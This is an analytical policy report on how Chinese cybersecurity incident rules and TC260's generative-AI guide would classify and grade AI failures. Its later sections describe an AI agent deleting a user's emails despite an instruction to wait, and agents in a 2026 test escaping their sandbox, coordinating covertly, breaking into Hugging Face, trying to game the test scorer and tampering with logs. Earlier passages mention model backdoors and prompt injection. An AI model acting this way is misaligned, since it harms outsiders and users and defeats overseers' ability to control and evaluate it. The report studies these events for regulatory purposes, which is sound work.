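The threshold is based on the number of people affected, not the number of records. If the 1.2 million entries belonged to 700,000 customers, some with several accounts, the leak would fall below the threshold and probably be graded general. A company may well not know how many people are affected after four hours. Reporting the higher grade and correcting it later is safest, since a late report can bring a heavier penalty if serious harm follows.

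### When the annex and the Standard disagree

In the annex, CAC kept the Standard's four grade names but added quantitative indicators. Any one of them can determine the grade without the assessor weighing importance, loss and social harm as under the Standard. A leak of a million people's data therefore counts the same at a game studio as at a hospital, and a 5 million yuan loss counts the same for a village clinic as for a state bank.

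An incident can therefore get different grades under the Standard and the annex, and either grade can be the higher one. The hospital leak of 60,000 patients' records was relatively major under the Standard because of its social harm, but it reaches only 6% of the annex's threshold for leaked data. By contrast, suppose a software fault in an unimportant system costs a large online retailer 6 million yuan, which it can easily afford, and has little social impact. This incident is general under the Standard's 2007 rule but relatively major under the annex.

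The Measures do not address conflicts between their annex and the Standard, but the annex should prevail for reporting because the Measures are binding and require operators to grade incidents by it. The Standard remains useful for identifying the incident type on the form, as JETRO advises companies to do.

The Standard's grade can still matter through the annex's catch-all, the last condition for a relatively major incident. If an assessor finds that a leak has seriously affected the public interest in part of a city, that finding also supports the view that the leak meets this condition, so the hospital would be wise to report it.

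Some industries have an additional grading scheme. The industry ministry's emergency plan for data security incidents uses the same four grade names but different criteria, and it covers even incidents that harm only the lawful rights of individuals or organisations. A telecoms company could have to grade the same leak under both the plan and the annex, and report it under the plan even if it is graded general under the annex.

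### Penalties and leniency

The authorities enforce the Measures with the penalties in existing data protection and cybersecurity laws, according to DLA Piper (2025); the Measures contain no fines of their own. Within the limits of those laws, the authorities can punish more severely if a late, missing or false report leads to serious harm. Both the company and the responsible individuals are liable.

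Penalties under the Cybersecurity Law became much harsher when amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. Before that, according to the Beijing police's penalty guidelines, an operator that broke its security duties, including the duty to report, first got a warning and was fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if it refused to correct the problem or harm followed. According to JETRO, the new Article 61 allows a fine for any violation, with a maximum in the worst cases of 10 million yuan for companies and 1 million for individuals. If the case involves personal information, the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for grave violations.

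An operator can get a reduced penalty, or none, if it had reasonable protections in place, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the harm and reported on time. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the draft required only best efforts to reduce harm, so the final wording puts more weight on results.

DLA Piper warns that reporting an incident may lead the authorities to examine the company's wider compliance, including whether it had its users' consent and sent data abroad lawfully. A company with compliance problems therefore has a reason to grade a borderline incident as general.

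### The AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, adding provisions on AI for the first time. Under the new Article 20, the state supports basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms, develops data and computing infrastructure, improves ethical rules, and strengthens risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision.

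These are all tasks for the state. JETRO describes the article as a statement of principle that creates no direct legal duty for companies, which seems right. The article does not define an AI incident, set a deadline or impose a penalty. Its commitment to risk monitoring and safety supervision could later serve as a legal basis for AI incident rules, but CAC would still have to write them.

Article 27 still requires network operators to keep emergency plans and report incidents that endanger cybersecurity. The Measures fill in the details without mentioning AI, so an AI developer has the same duty as any other operator. If a developer's agent deletes a client's database and the loss exceeds 5 million yuan, the client has four hours to report the deletion as a cybersecurity incident. But neither Article 27 nor the Measures clearly require anyone to report a death when a chatbot persuades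 a user to take a fatal dose of medicine, because no network, system or data was damaged.

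## TC260's 2025 guide for generative AI services

The Guide covers some of the cases that the Measures leave out, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

### From the 2024 draft to the final text

TC260 took comments on the draft guide from 18 to 31 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security*. The draft already had ten incident types and four grades, as MLex's *China's TC260 issues draft guidelines for generative AI security-emergency response* (2024) shows.

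The final version is dated 15 September 2025, but TC260 released it on 22 September, so some press reports give the later date. CAC issued the Measures in the same month.

The draft and the final text have the same number of incident types, four grades, three grading elements and four response phases. The first grading element may have changed. Digital Policy Alert describes it in the draft as an incident's impact on business operations and data, whereas MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) describes it in the final text as the importance of the affected AI services and data. If both summaries are accurate, the element changed from the severity of the impact to the importance of what was affected, which would bring the Guide closer to the Standard. But the difference could also come from two translations of the same Chinese phrase.

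TC260 may also have added reporting rules after the draft. Accounts of the final text describe numerical thresholds that trigger an immediate report to the authorities. Accounts of the draft do not mention these thresholds, though short summaries could have left them out.

TC260 wrote the Guide to help implement CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI. It is for both providers and the government departments that respond to incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. If both use it, companies and the officials who receive their reports will at least use the same terms.

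### The ten types applied to AI

The Guide's incident types follow clause 5.1 of the Standard, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). Both documents have ten types, so they are presumably the same. The table below shows how each could apply to a generative AI service. The cases in the first three rows come from accounts of the Guide or its draft, but the placement of tampering and backdoors is inferred from the Standard's subcategories. The other cases are illustrations.

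| Type | Example with a generative AI service |
|---|---|
| Information content | A chatbot gives misleading medical information or produces discriminatory text |
| Data security | Users' data leaks, or somebody tampers with the model |
| Network attack | An attacker plants a backdoor in the model, or somebody uses a model to produce an attack |
| Malware | Ransomware locks the servers that run the model |
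| Equipment failure | The cooling fails in a data centre and the chatbot goes offline |
| Improper operation | An engineer releases an untested version of the model by mistake |
| Security hazard | The software that serves the model has a known flaw that nobody has fixed |
| Abnormal behaviour | One account sends a million questions overnight |
| Force majeure | A flood cuts the power to the servers |
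| Other | Anything that fits none of the types above |

Most of the incidents in the last seven rows, such as a flooded data centre, could happen to any online company. The difficult AI cases are mainly in the first three rows.

The medical example comes from the draft. *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024), an article for the AI auditing company BABL AI, describes a case study in which an AI system gave misleading medical information, and the response was to stop the information spreading and correct it. Other case studies covered biased content and false information. All of these incidents can happen without an attacker or a broken server.

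The Guide therefore settles, for AI services, the conflict between the Standard's definition of an incident and its information content category by treating harmful output as an incident even if it causes no digital damage.

TC260 also seems to have moved information content incidents to the front of the list. The Standard lists malware first and information content fourth, while Lexis China and both MLex summaries list content first, then data, then attacks. The three summaries probably follow the Guide's own order, though they could match by chance.

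Tampering and backdoors are harder to classify than harmful text. If someone breaks into a provider's servers and changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, this is data tampering because weights are a record of information. The Standard puts data tampering under data security. If the change makes the model drop its safeguards whenever a user types a secret phrase, the attacker has also created a backdoor, which the Standard lists under network attack. Unlike a backdoor in ordinary software, which lets an intruder into a system, this one changes what the model tells people, and anyone who knows the phrase can use it through the normal chat window.

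Accounts of the Guide also differ on what counts as an AI cyberattack. Zhang and colleagues list "AI-generated cyberattacks" among the incidents it covers, while Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) mentions cyberattacks on generative AI. The Guide may well cover both, but they have different consequences for a provider. If criminals attack a chatbot company, the affected object is the company's own service. If they use the chatbot to write an attack on a hospital, the affected object is the hospital's systems, and the AI service works normally throughout. The hospital clearly has an incident to report under the Standard, but the AI provider may have nothing to grade except its model's part in the harm.

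### Grades and the duty to report at once

An incident's grade under the Guide depends on the affected object, business loss and social harm, as under the Standard. The main difference is that the affected object is an AI service and its data. The Guide also numbers the grades, with Level 1 as the most serious. Werner says that a manipulated model, or harmful output that disrupts public safety, could reach Level 1 under the draft.

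The rules for immediate reporting depart further from the Standard. Digital Policy Alert says that providers should report incidents immediately from Level 3 (relatively major) upwards and handle lower ones through routine reports. *China's Key Developments in Artificial Intelligence Governance in 2025*, a law-firm review on Mondaq, gives more detail. It names serious violations of core socialist values and large-scale data leaks as examples of incidents that are at least relatively major. A provider should report such an incident to the authorities at once if any of these is true:

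- it happens five times within 24 hours;
- it affects more than 10,000 users;
- it may have a bad effect on society.

According to Digital Policy Alert, the grade alone is enough, but according to the Mondaq review, one of the three conditions must also be met. The difference should rarely matter in practice, because almost any incident that deserves Level 3 "may" have a bad effect on society.

Because of the word "may", a provider has to report an incident that has reached Level 3 even if no one can yet show that it has harmed society. The names of the Standard's grading elements, by contrast, refer to loss and harm that have already happened.

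The threshold of 10,000 users is low. The Measures' annex starts at 1 million people for leaked personal information, and it has no threshold for people who receive harmful output. A chatbot with 100 million users would reach 10,000 if a fault affected one user in every 10,000, so even a rare fault could pass the limit in a day. A small provider with 8,000 customers could never reach it, and would have to rely on the other two conditions.

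The five-in-a-day rule partly settles where one AI incident ends and another begins. It lets a provider add up separate bad outputs, which neither the Standard's grading elements nor the annex's numerical conditions clearly do. But it misses failures that are spread out over time. A chatbot that gives four users a day the wrong dose of a medicine will have misled 360 people after 90 days without ever reaching five in a day. Taken literally, the rule also applies only to incidents that are already relatively major, so five minor errors in a day might not trigger it.

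The reference to core socialist values is another departure. Under the 2007 version of the Standard, social impact depended on an incident's reach and consequences. If a serious violation of these values is at least relatively major by its nature, an official can assign that grade by reading the text, without measuring how many people saw it or what they did afterwards. A mass data leak, by contrast, reaches the same level because of its size. Grading a violation by its nature is easier than testing for social harm, but it makes the grade depend on a political judgement.

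For example, a health chatbot with 200,000 users in one province might, after an update, tell parents to give twice the correct dose of a children's painkiller. Suppose 12,000 of them see the answer before the company takes the service offline for an afternoon, and no child comes to lasting harm. If the Guide's elements combine as they did in the 2007 rule, the incident is relatively major, the higher of its two grades. The short interruption is a minor loss, which is graded general, but the social harm affects the public interest in parts of several cities, which is graded relatively major. Because more than 10,000 users are affected, the company should report the incident at once.

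Under the Measures, the same company would probably have no duty to report. No personal information leaked, the loss is likely to be far below 5 million yuan, and the chatbot is not critical infrastructure. Only the annex's catch-all for comparable threats to the public interest could apply. The Guide, which is not binding, therefore covers more than the Measures in just the cases where AI differs from other software.

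### The four response phases

The Guide divides incident response into preparation, monitoring and early warning, emergency handling, and review and improvement. In the first phase, a provider forms a response team, writes plans for each type and grade of incident, runs drills, and builds a risk knowledge base and keyword libraries. Lexis China says the management steps come from GB/T 20985.1-2017, an existing national standard on managing information security incidents. In the second phase, the provider analyses service data and sets up automatic alerts. According to Zhang and colleagues, TC260 also recommends automated real-time monitoring of model inputs and outputs. When an incident occurs, the team assesses it, starts the right plan, investigates, fixes the problem, restores the service and tests it. Afterwards, the provider evaluates its response, runs simulations and records the lessons.

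Zhang and colleagues use slightly different names for the phases that match those in China's Emergency Response Law. The law's last phase is recovery and reconstruction, as after an earthquake. The Guide's last phase covers learning from the incident, which suits software better because a provider can restore an old version of a model in minutes but may need weeks to find out why the new one went wrong.

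The keyword libraries show that TC260 had in mind failures that a filter can detect from particular words, such as forbidden slogans. A keyword filter cannot catch a wrong painkiller dose, because the wrong answer differs from the right one by a single number.

### Cases at the edge of the Guide

Suppose a company uses a generative AI service to answer customers' emails and tells it never to issue refunds, but it refunds 400 customers anyway. There is no attacker, and the emails are polite and accurate, so the network attack and information content categories don't fit. Improper operation covers operating mistakes and abuse of permissions, but the Standard's subcategories seem to assume a human operator. Equipment failure is closer because it includes technical faults, but the servers and software ran normally. Abnormal behaviour covers abnormal access and traffic, and 400 refunds may produce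 neither. An assessor could defend equipment failure or "other", and two assessors might well choose differently.

This case is easier to grade than to classify by type. The company can count the refunds, and the Guide has an element for business loss. A model that acts against instructions does fall within the scheme, but an investigator would learn very little from the incident's type. Classifying it as "other" would group it with any event that TC260 did not foresee, and classifying it as a technical fault would group it with broken hard drives. Neither label would help a regulator notice that several companies' AI systems had started to ignore their instructions.

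Suppose a chatbot gives one user correct and detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. The incident would probably fall under the information content type, in the subcategory for other harmful content. The named subcategories include false information, pornography, fraud, and the promotion of violence and terrorism, but the instructions are true and do not promote anything.

The number of users and occurrences does not trigger reporting either, because there is only one of each. The remaining trigger is a possible bad effect on society, which this incident clearly could have. A sensible provider would report at once, but it would first have to grade the incident as relatively major based on harm that nobody has yet suffered. The Guide's elements, business loss and social harm, offer little basis for doing so. Real-time monitoring would at least make the provider more likely to notice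 the conversation.

The Guide applies least well to unreleased models, because TC260 wrote it to implement rules for public services and its grading starts with the importance of an AI service. An unreleased model has no users or revenue, so if researchers find in testing that it can write dangerous attack code, there is no service, business loss or social harm to grade. If somebody steals the model, the theft is an ordinary data security incident, but the scheme would still not account for the ability that made the theft dangerous.

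CAC's security assessment and the tests in GB/T 45654-2025 apply before release, but they check whether a product is fit for the public. They do not specify whom a developer should warn about an alarming test result, or how urgently.

### Content control, or a start on larger risks

Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, called the Guide a "genAI content control standard" in its headline, though it acknowledged that the Guide addresses a range of risks. Much in the Guide supports this label. Content seems to come first among the incident types, the preparation phase includes keyword libraries, and one of the clearest examples of a reportable incident is a serious violation of core socialist values. CSET judged the 2024 draft of GB/T 45654 similarly.

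Zhang and colleagues describe the Guide as China's first attempt at a structured emergency playbook for generative AI. They see it as part of a foundation for handling the much worse events they focus on, such as an AI system helping terrorists make a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developers' control. They think China already has the right sequence of phases, and that regulators could add tests for dangerous capabilities to the first two.

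These readings conflict less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues say that China's current rules mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophes, and they cite legal research by Zou and co-authors that found an emphasis on content safety throughout China's AI regulations. Trivium China's headline describes the Guide's present purpose, while Zhang and colleagues are more interested in what regulators could build on it.

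Their case is strongest on procedure. A provider with a response team, live monitoring and a habit of reporting to the authorities is better prepared for any emergency than one with none of these, whatever the team was originally for. Their case is weaker on substance. They compare their aim to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes that limit the losses, but most of the Guide is about limiting losses. It tells a provider what to do once its service has failed, and its preparation phase mostly covers getting ready to respond.

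Zhang and colleagues also argue that the numerical test thresholds in GB/T 45654-2025 show that regulators are willing to set "capability-based" safety standards. This goes too far, because the tests examine whether a model's training data and answers are acceptable, not how much the model could help someone do harm. A model could answer every test question acceptably and still be able to write attack code for a user who gets past its safeguards. The standard does show that Chinese regulators are willing to set numerical thresholds, which a future standard on dangerous capabilities would need.

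### TC260's other AI standards

GB/T 45654-2025, which complements the Guide, is the most important of TC260's finished AI standards. SAMR and the Standardization Administration issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025, the same day as the Measures. Its main clauses cover training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. One appendix lists the main risks in "training data and generated content". Another, which takes up more than half of the document, sets out ways to assess them. Both appendices are only informative.

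The 31 risks fall into five groups, which Zhang and colleagues summarise as content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. The standard also calls for providers to set up ways to respond quickly to emergencies, but gives less detail than the Guide. A provider can therefore use the standard to identify what it should prevent, and follow the Guide if one of those things happens.

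In the notes to its translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, CSET says the final version is much more detailed than the draft, for example on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. But it questions whether the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly. The same pressure applies to the Guide, which is easier to ignore. A company that releases a new version every few weeks has little time to investigate problems with the previous one.

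A companion standard on pre-training and fine-tuning data, also final since April 2025, has the same mix of aims. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft, notes that the draft's concept of safety includes protecting people from physical harm and preventing disinformation, as well as censoring criticism of the Party.

TC260 had set out a plan for this work in January 2025, in a draft "AI Safety Standards System" that lists existing and future technical standards. According to Zhang and colleagues, the plan is meant to implement the 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework. Because that framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, the plan gives TC260 a reason to write standards on those subjects later.

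In September 2025, days before the date on the Guide, TC260 also issued a specification for large AI models in government offices. Departments that use such models must keep operation logs for at least a year and leave a way for a person to take over, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. The specification covers the management of models, not incidents, but the logs are useful for grading. Without them, an office that discovers a wrong answer months later cannot tell how many people received it.

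### Drafts and proposals in 2026

In January 2026 TC260 published another draft practice guide, on the safe application of AI, subtitled "general principles", which suggests that more specific parts will follow. Its drafters include the data centres of the ministry of emergency management and the national health commission, an education ministry centre, a transport information centre, two large state banks, CNCERT, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. In health care, transport and banking, an AI system can injure people or lose their money without any attack on a network, so the bodies from these fields have reason to care about failures that the Standard handles badly.

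TC260's other projects at the time were about hardware. Bird & Bird reported at the end of 2025 that TC260 was planning practice guides on AI accelerator chips and on "all-in-one machines", which are computers that companies buy with a large model already installed. A company that runs a model on its own machine might not use an outside AI service, so a guide for service providers would fit it poorly.

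Judging by their titles, none of these projects is a standard for grading AI incidents, and it is unclear whether TC260 is preparing one. In May 2026, a federation of e-commerce companies in Guangxi, in southern China, did produce a draft that combines AI with the Standard's scheme. 广西电子商务企业联合会's *Technical Specification for AI Emergency Disposal of Network Data Asset Security Incidents* (2026) lists GB/T 20986-2023 among its references, but it covers the use of AI to handle data incidents, not incidents that AI causes. It is also only a discussion draft for a group standard, which an association writes for voluntary adoption. The draft gives the Standard its 2023 number but its 2007 title, which suggests that people who write such documents are still familiar with the older version.

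*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes a different approach. It comes from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and contributors came from Chinese and foreign technology companies and research institutes. Its definition of an AI incident covers harm that results, even indirectly, from the development, use or failure of an AI system. Its examples are injuries to people, disrupted critical infrastructure, violated rights and lost property.

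This definition is based on the AI system and its consequences, and it does not require damage to a network. The painkiller chatbot case would qualify once a child fell ill, and the unwanted refunds would qualify as a loss of property. Because the definition includes development, it also covers harm from unreleased models. It still requires consequences, so a dangerous ability that researchers find in a test would not be an incident.

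The project also compared how prepared 24 countries were for risks from advanced AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The World Internet Conference lists incident reporting, emergency response and post-incident review among the most evident gaps, but warns against reading the results as a ranking. Its definition has no official force in China, where a provider classifying an AI failure still has only the ten types to choose from.

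## An AI agent that deletes its user's data: OpenClaw in 2026

In early 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw gave Chinese officials a practical reason to worry about software that acts against its instructions. OpenClaw connects a large language model to a computer and its owner's files and accounts, and carries out tasks such as clearing an inbox or checking in for a flight. It is open-source, so anyone can download, run and change it.

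OpenClaw appeared in November 2025. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, wrote that it drew 2 million visitors in one week, according to CGTN (2026), and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu began renting out servers to run it. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that government agencies in cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi offered multimillion-yuan subsidies to startups that used it.

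### The Chinese warnings

On 5 February, the industry ministry's National Vulnerability Database warned mainly that attackers could take over copies of OpenClaw with weak or default settings. It also listed the agent's continuous operation and autonomous decisions as sources of risk.

CNCERT's alert of 10 March mostly concerned ordinary security risks, such as default settings that it called "extremely fragile" and web pages with hidden instructions (Jiang, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*, 2026). It also warned of the agent's own mistakes, or "misoperation", in which the agent misinterprets a command and deletes emails or core production data (Global Times, *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral*, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) adds that the deletion could be irrevocable.

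A day later, the ministry's database published "six dos and six don'ts" for offices, IT operations, personal assistants and financial trading. One was to give the agent only the access its task needs, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026).

Around the same time, state-owned enterprises and government agencies received notices about OpenClaw, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Some notices banned staff from installing it on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network. Others only required staff to get approval first. Several organisations told staff who had already installed it to inform their superiors, so that it could be checked and possibly removed.

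### Summer Yue's inbox

In one well-documented case in February, OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had used it for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble before connecting it to her main inbox. There she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She could not stop the deletions from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting OpenClaw, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

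Yue blamed a process called context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the agent software compresses the earlier part. Her main inbox was much larger than the test one, and she believed her instruction to wait had disappeared in the compression. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's settings. She said she might have missed one.

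This explanation is plausible, but it rests on Yue's own posts. The accounts also differ on the damage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent "tried to" delete her emails. If she stopped it before it deleted anything, the event was a near miss. The rest of this section assumes the emails were gone.

### Which category fits

**Data security** fits best, because data loss is one of its subcategories and a deleted email is lost data whatever deleted it. The industry ministry's emergency plan for data security incidents supports this, since it counts destroyed data as well as leaked data. The fact that Yue had given the agent access is only a weak objection. Most of the Standard's data security subcategories, such as theft and interception, involve someone who has no right to touch the data, but data can be lost without an intruder.

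The Chinese warnings bring to mind the category of **improper operation**. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a notice on using OpenClaw safely, calls the danger "hallucination and *wucaozuo*" (误操作), and *wucaozuo* is the Standard's word for an operating mistake. An official who had read such warnings would find the word in the Standard's list and might not consider the other categories.

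It is hard to say who made the mistake, because the category seems to assume a human operator. Treating Yue as the operator blames her even though her instruction was clear, while treating the agent as the operator puts a program in the role of a staff member. An assessor could reply that Yue's mistake was to rely on a written instruction as her only safeguard. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* recommends that the system itself enforce human approval before an agent deletes critical data, instead of leaving this to the prompt. But a missing safeguard explains only why nothing stopped the agent, not why it started deleting.

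**Equipment failure** includes technical faults, and software that loses its user's instruction arguably has one. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), from its public incident monitor, similarly classifies the case as a malfunction that harmed property, though the assessment is AI-generated and does not represent the organisation's official position. But compaction is a normal function of the agent, and nothing crashed or stopped working. The category better suits a different OpenClaw problem. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agents Cause Data Loss and Operational Disruption Due to Malfunctions* (2026) reports that platform updates led to widespread outages as well as deletions, and an outage after a bad update is a technical fault in the usual sense.

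The **abnormal behaviour** category mainly covers unusual access and traffic, so it fits this incident less well than its English name suggests. Hundreds of deletions within minutes might set off an alarm at an email provider, but the access itself was normal because the agent was using a valid login for a job its owner had given it.

This incident fits data loss, so it does not belong in **Other**, which is for incidents that fit none of the other nine categories. **Other** would, however, avoid a misleading label.

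An assessor who follows the list should therefore choose the data security category. Before the deletion, the setup could have counted as a security hazard, because the agent had full access to a mailbox and only a one-sentence instruction restrained it.

### One failure, three grades

Yue's mailbox is an object of general importance, the loss was small and the harm affected one person, so her case is a general incident at most. It may not be an incident at all, because the Standard's definition requires a negative effect on the state, society or economy.

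The Beijing Administration for Market Regulation's draft standard, *Preparation guidelines for government departments' information security emergency plans* (2025), covers more small incidents. Its sample plan rates an incident as general if it harms particular people or organisations and has almost no effect on the public. The plan also adds a fifth level below general, which the department handles itself, for lesser cases of destroyed data and broken systems.

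In a hypothetical case, a national ministry uses the same agent to clean up the production database of its licensing system. An official tells the agent to propose deletions and wait for approval, but the agent loses the instruction when its context is compacted and deletes a week of records. The system is down for five hours, and rebuilding the records is very expensive, though the ministry can bear the cost. This is a major incident under the 2007 rule because a particularly important system suffered a severe loss.

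The table keeps the loss at "severe" and changes only the owner of the data. It leaves out social impact, which could raise any of the grades.

| Whose data the agent deletes | Importance of the system | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A self-employed translator's | General | General |
| A city licensing office's | Important | Relatively major |
| A national ministry's | Particularly important | Major |

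The agent fails in the same way in all three rows. If the ministry had a backup from an hour earlier, its loss might be minor, and the incident would be graded general, like the translator's. The grade therefore depends on the victim's work and how well the victim prepared, and doesn't measure how badly the agent behaved.

The Measures could give the ministry's case the same grade on other grounds. If the licensing system is critical infrastructure, losing its main functions for more than three hours is a major incident, and the ministry has one hour to report it. If it is not, the deletion is harder to grade, because the annex's thresholds for personal information are based on how many people's data leaked, and nothing leaked here. To grade it as major, the ministry would have to show a direct loss of at least 20 million yuan, or argue that the incident threatened national security or public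 order. The draft annex of December 2023 covered important data that was lost as well as stolen or altered, but only if the loss threatened national security and social stability.

### What the record leaves out

The finished record of Yue's case would read "data security, data loss, general", the same as if a clerk had thrown away an old hard drive.

The right repair depends on the cause. CNCERT's alert describes an agent that misinterprets its user. If the language model is at fault, a better one may help, and according to the Jian Qiao notice, the problem is most obvious with small or old models. On Yue's account, the instruction was clear but the agent software dropped it. A better model would not help much if it never received the instruction.

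The record also treats the deletion as a single event in one mailbox. Unlike a careless clerk's mistake, a fault in an agent's software is shared by every copy of the same version. The Jian Qiao notice cites monitoring data showing more than 340,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the public internet. If one in a thousand deleted something valuable in a given month, there would be 340 incidents, nearly all graded general, and probably nobody would have to report any of them under the Measures.

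Copies of OpenClaw that share a fault may not all fail. Yue's agent worked for weeks on a small inbox, and OpenClaw behaves differently depending on the model and permissions its user chooses. But every copy has the same weakness, and a user with a large inbox may be the first to trigger it. *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, by the security company Trend Micro, argues more broadly that unintended actions affect all agents of this type. If so, a regulator would want to compare incidents across products as well as across copies of the same product.

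Finally, the record does not help anyone decide who should repair the fault. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) lists a Chinese press headline about who pays when a "cyber secretary" deletes emails on its own initiative. The candidates include the user who granted access, the programmers who maintain OpenClaw, the company that trained the model, and the cloud company that sold the package with one-click installation. The Beijing draft's sample plan makes whoever runs a system responsible for it, and the Measures likewise require the operator to report incidents. In the ministry's case, the operator is the ministry itself, which cannot repair OpenClaw for anyone else.

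Chinese guidance on OpenClaw addresses cloud providers as well as individual users. China Daily's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* describes the advice to individuals, such as installing the agent only on a separate device or an isolated virtual machine. A cloud company that hosts thousands of copies is well placed to notice the same deletion happening to many customers, and it might count as a provider under the Guide. But the Guide's five-in-a-day rule would probably not cover a series of emptied personal mailboxes, because each one is at most a general incident.

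### Does the cause belong in the investigation?

A defender of the Standard could reply that a grade is meant to direct the response. Officials need to know within hours how much damage there is and who should take command. They can find out why it happened later, when they have the logs. The same fault hit the ministry's database and Yue's mailbox, but only the database needs a national response, so the grade should depend on the affected object.

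This reply is convincing as far as the grade is concerned. Yue, an expert with full access to her own machine, was still unsure about part of the explanation afterwards. An official who had to assess the cause before setting a grade would either guess or lose time. The notices to state bodies followed the same logic, because they restricted the agent where a mistake would do the most harm, while companies elsewhere went on promoting it.

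The reply works less well for the incident's category, which already depends partly on cause. If a flood destroys the ministry's records, the category is force majeure, and if a virus does, it is malware. Both categories identify why the data disappeared, but if an AI agent destroys the records, the best available category identifies only the data loss.

The cause can also affect the first hour of the response. Staff who see "data loss" may begin by restoring the backup, but if the agent is still running with the same access, it could delete the restored records too. Yue had to stop the program before doing anything else, and staff would know to do the same if the label identified the agent as the cause.

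How well an investigation fills the gap depends on the incident's grade. After a major incident, the Measures require the ministry to report on the cause and later review the incident. In the Beijing draft's sample plan, the department reviews its incidents, sends the result to its leadership within 20 days and keeps a library of cases. This would preserve a record of what caused a smaller incident, but only inside one department. Private users have no such procedure, and nobody has to investigate for them.

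CNCERT learned about the danger without any of this and warned the whole country. The vulnerability database and CNCERT's alerts cover products rather than single victims, which suits a fault that every copy shares. But Yue's case had been public for about two weeks before CNCERT's alert, and it had attracted attention because she was an AI safety expert at Meta who had lost control of her own agent. An office worker in Wuxi who lost the same number of emails would have had no duty to report it, and probably nobody would have paid attention. If deletions like that are the first sign of a fault, the authorities may not get an official report of the cause until one hits a ministry.

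## AI agents that break into outside systems: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, had no part in the test. The attack therefore harmed an outsider, whereas Summer Yue's agent damaged its own user's mailbox.

### From a test to a break-in

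The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of what followed, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

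The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack publicly, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know which model powered it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to find out whether its own data was safe.

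On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems. The next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI announced the link between its agents and the attack on 21 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed sources who said that by then the FBI knew about the attack and Hugging Face had long since contained it.

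OpenAI let three outsiders spend six days on its premises examining the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were staff members of METR, which measures what AI models can do, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to the summary in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

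The motive is less certain. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheats and also tried to tamper with logs. The difference matters much more to OpenAI than to Hugging Face, because a model that targets the scorer is interfering with how its developer evaluates it.

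### An attack that nobody ordered

If all the parties were Chinese, Hugging Face's incident would clearly be a network attack under the Standard, because the agents entered its systems without permission and took credentials and data. The only other serious candidate is a data security incident, since the agents copied private files, but most of the response went into removing an intruder.

Hugging Face could have chosen this category on 16 July, before anyone had identified the source. Most of the subcategories describe a method, and none requires the assessor to know who the attacker was or what they wanted.

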